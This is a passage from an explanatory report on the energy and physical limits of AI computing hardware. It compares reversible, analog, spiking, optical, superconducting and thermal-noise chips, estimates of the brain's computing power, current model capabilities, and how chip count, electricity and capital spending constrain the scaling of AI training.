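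Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, calculate how much memory and time a reversible computer needs for a chain of stages, each of which uses only the result of the one before. With k registers, each able to hold one full state of the computation, a machine can complete 2^(k−1) stages without erasing anything. Each extra register doubles the number of stages but nearly triples the work. Eleven registers are enough for 1,024 stages, but Bennett's scheme takes 59,049 steps, about 58 times as many as an ordinary computer. With 1,024 registers, the computation would take 2,047 steps.

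Reversible steps also give off some heat unless they are infinitely slow, so a machine that avoids every erasure can use more energy than one that erases occasionally. Thumann and Soloveichik proved that the most energy-efficient schedule for a long chain of stages repeats a fully reversible block and erases one state after each block. Suppose a reversible step uses one unit of energy, an erasure uses eight, and the machine has four registers. The best block covers four stages with nine reversible steps and one erasure, which takes 17 units, or 4.25 per stage. Erasing every old state immediately would take 9 units per stage. If an erasure uses less energy than a reversible step, the machine should erase every old state immediately, and extra memory saves no energy.

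### Recycling the charge

The Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, is tiny compared with what chips waste today. An H100 uses 17,000 times that much energy for each switch, mostly to charge wires. Reversible logic is useful long before chips approach the limit because it lets a circuit recover the charge.

An ordinary chip connects a wire suddenly to the full supply voltage. In an adiabatic circuit the supply voltage itself rises slowly, and the wire's voltage follows just behind it. If the rise takes a time T, the charge CV flows as a steady current CV/T, and the heat released in a resistance R is

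(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

If the supply voltage rises over a period 100 times as long as RC, the circuit loses 1% of CV² as heat instead of the usual 50%. The supply voltage then ramps down, and the charge returns to the supply.

To recover the charge on a wire, an adiabatic circuit must open a path back to the supply, and it can open the right path only if it still holds the information that set the wire's value. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, points out that an adiabatic gate that erases a bit therefore loses energy on the scale of CV², not just the Landauer minimum.

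Slowing down eventually stops saving energy because transistors leak the whole time. The loss from the ramp falls as 1/T and the loss from leakage grows with T, so the total is lowest where the two are equal. Adiabatic circuits are also larger, because most designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. These designs also need supply voltages that rise and fall in two, four or eight staggered phases. Thornton adds that adiabatic circuits charge every node in every cycle, even when its value hasn't changed. In an ordinary chip perhaps a tenth of the circuit charges up per cycle, so an adiabatic version would have to recover about 90% of its energy to use no more than the ordinary chip.

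Slower chips do less work, so operators would need more of them. N chips at speed v do N × v operations per second. If the heat per operation is proportional to speed, they give off heat proportional to N × v², so the rate of computing is proportional to √(heat × N). Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, found a law of this form for reversible computers in general, with mass in place of N. With a fixed heat budget, a reversible computer can therefore double its total rate of computing by using four times the hardware, while a computer that erases bits gains nothing because its rate is proportional to its heat.

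FirstPrinciples reports Earley's example of a chip whose power falls to a quarter when its clock rate halves. Two of these chips at half speed do the work of one at full speed using half the power. If the chips were H100s, the second would cost $30,000 at 2023 prices and save about $1,500 of electricity over five years. The trade makes sense only if chips become much cheaper or the buyer can't get more power, and some data centres already can't. Cooler chips could also be stacked higher, because heat is the main obstacle to tall stacks.

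### The test chips

According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026), about a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic test chips from ordinary transistors. Many worked, but none grew to a commercially useful size. DeBenedictis blames the power supply, in which energy swings back and forth between the chip and an inductor, a coil that stores it for part of each cycle. The reversible version of a chip needs about as much power flowing through its circuits as the original. It saves energy by recovering most of what flows through, so losing even a small percentage in the coil produces a lot of heat.

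Coils on ordinary chips lose far more than a few percent of their energy each cycle. A coil with quality factor Q keeps about e^(−2π/Q) of it, or 53% at a typical Q of 10. A power supply using such coils would only roughly halve energy use, however efficient the logic was.

DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which store energy in the motion of electrons and need much less space. He estimates that a single layer could handle about 425 milliwatts on Intel's Horse Ridge, a 16-square-millimetre chip that controls quantum computers and uses at most 165 milliwatts at its coldest stage. Converting an accelerator such as NVIDIA's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

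The most advanced prototype is Ice River, a test chip from Vaire Computing, the London company that Earley co-founded. Its power supply and logic are on the same piece of silicon. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines a recovery factor R as the energy the logic uses divided by the energy lost per cycle, so the share recovered is 1 − 1/R. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the company's figures for R at 500 megahertz on a 22-nanometre process. They are 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, or 44% and 29% of the energy recovered. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* also reports a saving of about 30%, from a test in August 2025.

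Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, reported that simulations run before the chip arrived had predicted it would recycle 50% of its energy. Kahn (2025) reported in May Vaire's claim that its technology could halve the electricity that many computations need, but the adder fell well short of that.

Even 29% may overstate the gain, because the test seems to have compared two ways of powering the circuit rather than comparing a reversible adder with the best ordinary one. In Works in Progress, Vaire's chief executive, Rodolfo Rosini, concedes that reversible logic's added complexity offsets some of the savings. By comparison, a single ordinary process upgrade, from TSMC's N3E to N2P, saves 36%.

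Vaire's second chip aims for competitive speed, power and area. As of September 2026, none of the articles listed on Vaire's website announced a result from it. DeBenedictis told Science News that the company is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. He is probably right, but the company still has a long way to go. Nobody has published the energy per operation of a complete reversible processor running a neural network. Thornton expects the first uses to be highly repetitive tasks, with ordinary logic handling control.

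### Analog arithmetic inside memory

Analog in-memory chips multiply inputs by weights where the weights are stored, which saves the time and energy of fetching the weights from separate memory chips. In a common design, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage representing the input drives a current through the cell equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. One read can do hundreds of multiplications and additions.

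Single analog blocks can be much more energy-efficient than digital circuits. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites an analog design that reached 128 trillion 8-bit-equivalent operations per joule, compared with 5 trillion for a digital circuit at the same voltage and feature size. But a converter has to turn the analog total on the wire into a digital number. For the low-precision formats of language models, the converter uses most of the energy, according to *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes adding an analog stage that rescales the signals, which handles a wider range of inputs without using more energy, though this has only been shown in modeling so far.

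Efficiency depends heavily on numerical precision. The block in *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) does 1,023 trillion operations per joule with 1-bit inputs and 2-bit weights, but 8.4 trillion with 7-bit inputs and 4-bit weights. In a simulated complete system, buffers and wiring used most of the energy. The design in *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) was 92% accurate on the small task of sorting spoken keywords into twelve classes. At system level it was 2.2 times as efficient as earlier designs, after adjusting for precision and manufacturing process.

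Whole-chip measurements are a better guide. IBM's 64-core analog processor, described in 2023, does between 2.5 and 9.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, depending on how accurately it reads its memory. That puts it roughly between an H100 and a Rubin, which is impressive for a 14-nanometre process but far short of a 100-fold improvement. *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age* reports that the chip matched conventional software on a language task, but that chips able to run whole workloads need further advances.

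Size is the other obstacle. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a block based on stacked flash memory that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 14,600 square millimetres, or 17 chips of the largest size a lithography machine can print. Flash is also slow to write and wears out, so it suits fixed weights but not the temporary data that a model stores for each conversation.

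### Spiking chips

A spiking chip imitates the way nerve cells communicate. Each artificial neuron adds up incoming pulses and sends one of its own only when the total passes a threshold. Memory sits next to the neurons, and idle parts use little power. Such a chip would move less data and do fewer multiplications by zero.

In 2025, a team that included Intel researchers ran a language model on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. In preliminary results, it was up to three times as fast as comparable models on a small GPU and used half the energy. The model had 370 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as a 70-billion-weight model. Intel's largest spiking system, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons, and in 2024 Intel claimed it could perform up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. That figure is for networks with few connections, where the system can skip most of the work, while Rubin's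 8 to 11 trillion is calculated without any skipping. Most large models have dense connections, so developers would have to redesign them to benefit.

### Arithmetic with light

Optical processors encode numbers in the brightness or phase of light. A modulator that lets through 30% of a beam multiplies its value by 0.3, and a detector hit by several beams adds their values. Light doesn't have to charge wires as electrical signals do, and one channel can carry many colours at once, each with its own data.

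The US company Lightmatter published measurements of a complete optical processor in *Nature* in 2025. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, including the laser light, and ran standard neural networks at close to normal accuracy. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, a little over half of the H100's figure. Multiplying with light uses almost no energy, but the numbers start and end as electrical signals, so the processor uses energy to convert them, as analog memory chips do.

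Optical parts also have to be about as large as the wavelength of the light. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a sceptical blog post from Splitting Infinity, puts them at 10 to 100 times the size of transistors. It reports that optical computing start-ups have moved into links between ordinary chips. Light is better suited to links because the data has to travel anyway.

### Superconducting logic

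Some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. Circuits made from them switch in a few trillionths of a second, so they could run far faster than silicon, where heat limits the clock rate. In the usual design, each switching operation releases about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, 1/240 of what an H100 uses for one.

Cooling cancels this advantage. Real refrigerators need between 300 and 1,000 joules to remove one joule of heat at 4 kelvin. At 500 joules, the switch uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules including cooling, twice as much as in the H100.

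Adiabatic superconducting circuits use less energy because they switch gradually. A 4-bit processor that Yokohama National University presented in 2020 used about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per superconducting switch. Multiplying by 1,000 to account for cooling gives 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, 1/34 of the H100's figure. A basic gate needs about six of these switches, which reduces the advantage to roughly sixfold, before counting memory. Nobody has built a large, dense superconducting memory, and the whirlpool memory bit that physicists in Jerusalem reported in September 2026 is a single device. The largest superconducting circuits have around a million switches, compared with 336 billion transistors in Rubin.

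### Chips that use thermal noise

Digital chips use energy to keep thermal noise from flipping their bits, whereas a thermodynamic chip computes with the noise. Its circuits fluctuate at random, and the connections between them make some combinations of values more likely than others. Reading the values at intervals gives random samples from a chosen probability distribution, and some kinds of AI model need such samples.

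In 2025 the US company Normal Computing published results from eight such circuits on a circuit board, which drew random samples and inverted small matrices. The same year another US company, Extropic, estimated that its design could match a GPU on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate is for a future chip and rests on simulation and measurements of small parts. The task was also very different from what data centres run. Large language models spend nearly all their energy on matrix multiplication and memory access, so a more efficient sampler would hardly change their energy use.

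### Quantum computers

Quantum computers use interference between many possible states to solve certain problems, including factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, in far fewer steps than conventional computers. In October 2025 Google reported that its Willow chip had run one physics calculation 13,000 times as fast as a leading supercomputer. Quantum computers offer no such shortcut for ordinary arithmetic, and each of their error-corrected operations is thousands of times slower than a transistor operation.

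### Products, prototypes and proposals

| Candidate | On sale | Working in a laboratory | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Nothing | Adders and shift registers | An AI accelerator |
| Analog in-memory | A few small chips for cameras and similar devices | A 64-core processor | A data-centre chip for large models |
| Spiking | Small chips for sensors | A system with a billion neurons | Large language models at competitive cost |
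| Optical | Links between chips | A complete processor | One that beats a current GPU on energy |
| Superconducting | No general processors | A 4-bit processor | A large computer with its own memory |
| Thermal noise | Nothing | Eight coupled circuits | The 10,000-fold saving |

None of these is a replacement for a GPU in 2026. Splitting Infinity treats the long record of failed attempts as evidence that none will be. The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because for most of that time silicon improved so quickly that rivals were out of date before they reached the market. Now that logic density is on course to double only about every six years, a rival has more time to catch up.

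Any replacement for silicon logic would need a way to pay for its development, as CMOS did through sales of small computers. Analog chips and optical links are beginning to find a market, but reversible computing, the candidate with the most room to improve, has none. A wholesale replacement of silicon logic in AI accelerators before the mid-2030s therefore looks unlikely. Optical links and analog blocks inside otherwise ordinary silicon systems are much more likely.

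## How much hardware does human-level intelligence need?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Its neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and signals travel along them at 100 metres per second at most, so general intelligence does not need gigahertz clock rates. It is much less clear how much silicon would match the brain, and estimates range from one graphics card to a million data-centre chips.

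### Converting a brain into FLOP/s

The most thorough estimate is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its main method counts signals. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, called a spike, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. Each synapse has its own strength, so an arriving spike does roughly what one weight does in an artificial neural network. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

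synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. If each arriving spike requires 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything the brain does, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

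Another method starts from a part of the brain whose work engineers can already reproduce. Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes about 10⁹ calculations per second, then scaled up to the whole brain to get his figure of 10¹⁴. That figure falls inside Carlsmith's range, though the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

These figures are estimates of how much hardware would probably be enough, and the minimum may be lower. Carlsmith compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build one, though fewer might do. The figures also assume that the right software already exists and that memory can supply data fast enough for the arithmetic.

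Neuroscience is too immature to narrow the range much. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but no simulation yet behaves like the real worm across a wide variety of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe every signal in it, but the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information.

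### The brain against a 2026 chip

If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does 50 trillion FLOP per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin chip does 8 to 11 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, which would make the brain about five times as efficient. One Rubin chip does as many operations per second as 18 to 25 brains, and uses 90 to 130 watts for each brain it matches.

Whether Rubin is more efficient than the brain depends on where the brain falls in Carlsmith's range. If the brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s, Rubin is already about 20 times as efficient. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it is about 500 times as efficient as Rubin and roughly level with the estimated ceiling for silicon at 4-bit precision.

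An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. With its 2023 price of $30,000 spread over five years, the chip and its electricity cost about 75 cents an hour.

| FLOP/s needed | Who suggests it | FLOP per joule at 20 W | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.01 | under 1 cent |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, central | 5 × 10¹³ | 1 | $0.75 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 100 | $75 |
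| 10²⁰–10²¹ | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 5 × 10¹⁸–5 × 10¹⁹ | 100,000–1 million | $75,000–$750,000 |

These costs leave out buildings and networking, and they assume that the chips run at peak speed, which real workloads rarely come near.

### The pessimistic estimate

The last row comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Its target is AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI and had written a doctoral thesis on devices that might beat the 60-millivolt limit.

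They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less efficient. They expected hardware to improve at most 100-fold in 15 years, because transistors have no real successor. That is close to the 75-fold improvement estimated to remain in silicon. A 100-fold improvement would bring the last row down to between $750 and $7,500 an hour, still far above $25.

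Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were very unsure how closely AI's computation must match the brain's, so they did not rule out cheap AI on these grounds. They gave an 80% chance that AI would need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times the brain's computation. Combined with their hardware forecast, this gave a 16% chance that AI would cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten events, including 40% for AI learning faster than people do, 60% for cheap robots and 70% for avoiding derailment by war, and gets 0.4% for all ten together. If low running costs were certain, the total would rise only to 2.5%. Most of the doubt about 2043 therefore comes from factors other than chip efficiency.

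In 2015, Tim Dettmers, who later argued that GPUs would stop improving, made a similar estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith reports it as 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and groups it with estimates that count possible computations inside each neuron's branches.

The brain cannot be doing 10²¹ operations per second the way a chip does them. At body temperature the Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. That leaves fewer than seven erasures for each operation, but even a 4-bit multiplication in ordinary logic takes about 30 switches. The brain probably operates far below this bound. The physicist David Wolpert said that Landauer's principle would substantially overestimate the brain's computation, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to pass along a single bit (Open Philanthropy's *A conversation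 with Professor David Wolpert* (2020)).

A figure like 10²¹ makes more sense as an estimate of the computation needed to simulate the brain's biology in detail, which is a different task from doing what the brain does. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a calculator that is multiplying them, which is orders of magnitude slower. Similarly, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, but one programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate it perfectly. Imperfect imitations that played the same games had run on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

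Byrnes concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough for human-level intelligence. He gives a 75% chance that an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann could run on one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, a 2022 graphics card that does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He assumes a few years of work on efficiency after people learn how to build such an AI.

Memory is the weak point of that forecast. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, partly because of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card holds only 24 gigabytes. If every synapse stores about 5 bits, the total is around 60 terabytes. Holding that would take hundreds of GPUs, and a single Rubin chip would need almost three seconds to read it once. So the hardware requirement may depend more on how much a brain's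 memory can be compressed than on FLOP/s.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that if evolution has already pushed the brain close to the physical limits of efficiency, machines that match it would have little room left to improve. Human-level AI would then arrive only near the end of Moore's law and improve slowly afterwards. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after the first human-level AI.

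Cannell estimates the least power a brain-like machine could use from its wiring and its synapses:

1. A wire that signals reliably loses at least about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit for every nanometre of its length. The brain's wiring adds up to roughly a billion metres and carries about 10 bits per second, which comes to 1 watt.
2. A synapse works like an analog multiplier. To be accurate to 8 bits it has to move about 100,000 charged particles, at about 0.1 electronvolts each. For the whole brain this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

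Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts, which would be within about a factor of ten of the minimum power for a machine of its size. He puts GPUs within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits.

Others put the brain much further from the thermodynamic limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had claimed a gap of about six orders of magnitude, according to *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study that found that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy.

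Most of this disagreement comes from measuring the brain against different energy minimums. The synapse in Cannell's second step uses about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, half a million times the Landauer limit. A brain could therefore be close to Cannell's minimum and still use a million times the Landauer limit.

Both steps in Cannell's argument for a minimum are open to challenge. Moving a bit along a wire erases nothing, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum loss per nanometre. Byrnes makes this point about nerve fibres, which use energy in proportion to their length without doing any irreversible computation. Cannell replies in effect that light and superconductors, which could avoid wire losses, are impractical inside a chip. That is fair for the next decade or so, but it makes the minimum an engineering limit.

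The second step depends on 8-bit accuracy. The number of particles grows about fourfold with each extra bit, so a 5-bit synapse, near the measured average that Cannell cites, would need about 1/64 as much energy. Cannell responds that the few high-precision synapses dominate the total energy. But silicon at its estimated efficiency limit would do a 4-bit operation with about an eighth of the energy of Cannell's ideal synapse, and 4 bits are enough for today's AI models.

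*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* does not fully accept the reply to Cannell, and lists a more modest form of the claim, that the brain is near the best a practical 10-watt computer can do. This may well be true, but data centres can use far more than 10 watts.

### What depends on matching 20 watts

A commenter on Cannell's post objected that energy is not the binding constraint, and the prices above support this. A machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, about as much as 29 H100s. Those chips cost about $21 an hour including electricity, which is below Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's target of $25. Energy would become the main cost only if chips got about ten times cheaper without getting more efficient.

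In 2023, the same $25 paid for about 33 H100s, or 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at peak. With performance per dollar growing 49% a year, it pays for about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2026, the top of Carlsmith's main range. Hardware that can do the arithmetic is therefore already affordable for every estimate in that range.

The brain's efficiency matters more for robots that carry their own batteries and for the number of human-level AI workers a power station could support. It also affects how much chips could improve after AI matches people, but only if Cannell's minimum applies to silicon.

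Heat limits thinking speed less than Cannell suggests. He calculates that an artificial brain as efficient as a real one, but running 1,000 times faster, would use 10 kilowatts. Spread over the brain's surface, this is about 100 watts per square centimetre, less than the roughly 135 that Nvidia's Rubin chip already gives off. Running it a million times faster would take 10 megawatts and make it hotter than the surface of the Sun. By Cannell's numbers, today's cooling would allow a machine to do a thousand days of human thinking in a day, if someone could build hardware as efficient as the brain.

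### Learning from less

Running a trained system takes far less computing than training it. Carlsmith's example is a 2010s image classifier that used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and a billion times as many to train. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years does about 10²⁴ FLOP and uses about 5 megawatt-hours, roughly half the electricity an average American home uses in a year. A training run of 10 gigawatt-hours uses 1,900 times as much energy as the brain does over those 30 years.

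MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people. Counting words gives a similar gap, of about 50,000 times. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in 30 years, whereas Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or perhaps 11 trillion words.

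Part of this gap may never close. Evolution gave people brains suited to learning language, and children learn from sight, touch and their own experiments, which a word count leaves out. Models also know far more facts than any person, and some of their extra reading went into learning those facts. Still, the brain shows that learning from much less is physically possible, so software could improve a lot even on existing chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training algorithms improve about threefold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold gain would take between ten and eleven years.

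### What models already do on ordinary chips

Unlike brain comparisons, current AI systems show what people have achieved with a known kind of hardware. Developers do not usually publish the size of their best models, but a model that uses a trillion weights for each token and writes 50 tokens a second does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This is a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, and the model writes more than ten times as fast as people speak. In NVIDIA's test at 50 tokens a second, each request used 1/32 of a Rubin chip, or about 72 watts.

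Such models have improved quickly. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, mostly in software, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

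The same models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

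Results from inside the AI companies are also more modest than the METR horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, and the gap is growing. He is right that a 27-hour horizon on a benchmark does not mean 27 hours of ordinary work, but by OpenAI's figures, success on the shorter tasks still doubled in seven months.

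Faster chips may not fix the remaining weaknesses of AI models. Developers improve models most easily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This requires a quick and reliable way to tell what worked, and none exists for choosing a good research question. More computing power allows more attempts but does not provide a way to judge them.

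The cost of running the models still matters. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and cheaper computing would let people use more. The computing power used in the largest training runs has also grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. There is therefore good evidence that intelligence needs a lot of computing, but not that it has to wait for faster chips. Models that can do a day's skilled software work already run on accelerators with lower clock rates than the Pentium 4 of 2002.

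## Can more chips make up for better chips?

Limits on clock rate, density and heat apply to each chip separately, so a developer who needs more computing power can simply buy more chips. The computation that goes into training a model is

FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training

Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
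|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 27% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 33% |

Multiplied together, these factors give 3.6-fold growth a year. (A direct fit to the models' total computation gives 4.2-fold, because some models lack data for some factors.) If chips had not improved, training computation would still have grown 2.6-fold a year, doubling every nine months instead of every six and a half.

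Longer runs can't go on contributing a third of the growth. If runs keep getting 1.53 times longer each year, a three-month run becomes a 16-month run within four years, so long that the model is out of date before it is finished. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 for this reason, unless developers make up for it with more chips.

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

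Single sites have grown faster still. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so about 70% of the growth came from using more electricity and the rest from better chips.

### From one gigawatt to 1% of the world's electricity

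A 2,300-watt Rubin does 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second. The servers, network and cooling around it also need power, so Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to get the power of the whole site, which makes 5,750 watts per Rubin. One gigawatt would therefore run about 174,000 Rubins, with a combined peak speed of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is three million times Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

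The world uses about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 3,500 gigawatts on average. One percent of that is 35 gigawatts, enough for about 10²³ FLOP/s.

Epoch AI puts the largest training runs at somewhat over 100 megawatts. The number of chips and the speed of each have together raised the FLOP/s of the largest runs 2.4-fold a year. If energy efficiency stayed fixed, power would have to rise just as fast:

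| Power of one training run | Peak 8-bit FLOP/s | Years of growth from 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 3 × 10²¹ | 2.6 |
| 35 gigawatts (1% of world electricity) | 10²³ | 6.7 |
| 3,500 gigawatts (all of it) | 10²⁵ | 12 |

A single run could therefore keep growing for years on today's chips, but the world's AI chips as a whole would reach the limit of the electricity supply much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that all those sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, which is already close to 1% of world supply. If their total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year at fixed efficiency, they would need all of the world's electricity in about five years. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, it would take about eight, so growth has to slow in either case.

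### Electricity

Power plants and grid connections take years to build, and in the United States both generation and demand have been flat for decades. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI companies have avoided slow grid connections by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. xAI used this approach to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

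Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably supply enough power, because operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the electricity. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power for five years would cost about $5 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost of the data centre and five years of power by only 12%.

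Forecasts of data centres' electricity demand vary widely. On the present trend, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, close to the 120 gigawatts that all US industry used on average in 2025. *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports an International Energy Agency forecast that all the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Both forecasts can be right only if AI data centres outside the United States stay small or many of the American ones run below capacity.

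A frontier training run could need 10 gigawatts of power by the end of the decade, while the biggest power plant in the United States generates about 7. Developers would then have to link several sites.

### Chips and memory

A silicon wafer holds about 60 pieces of the size Rubin uses, and each Rubin needs two. A gigawatt of Rubins would take about 6,000 wafers if every piece worked, and perhaps twice as many in practice. A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, so printing the processors is not the main difficulty.

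Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory held back AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Packaging mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips and takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Each Rubin carries 288 gigabytes, so a gigawatt of them needs 50 million gigabytes. Factories that switch to high-bandwidth memory produce much less memory for everything else, and in 2026 the shortage spread to phones and computers. New memory factories take years to build.

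The leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled that year. If the three companies started with a quarter of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it after three years and could then grow only as fast as the total.

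### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, according to earnings releases and calls cited in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon plans to spend the most, $220 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that the four largest spenders spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

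This pace can't last long. In that quarter, every one of the five companies except Microsoft spent more on capital projects than its operations brought in. If spending kept rising by 84% a year from $828 billion, it would exceed the output of the US economy in about six years. Investors may still pay for the next step or two. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

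Better chips will matter more once spending levels off. At the recent pace of improvement, a constant budget would buy 49% more computing power each year. If chips stopped improving, the same budget would buy the same amount every year. The world's total would then grow by a smaller percentage each year, and would stop growing once purchases only replaced worn-out chips.

### Distance

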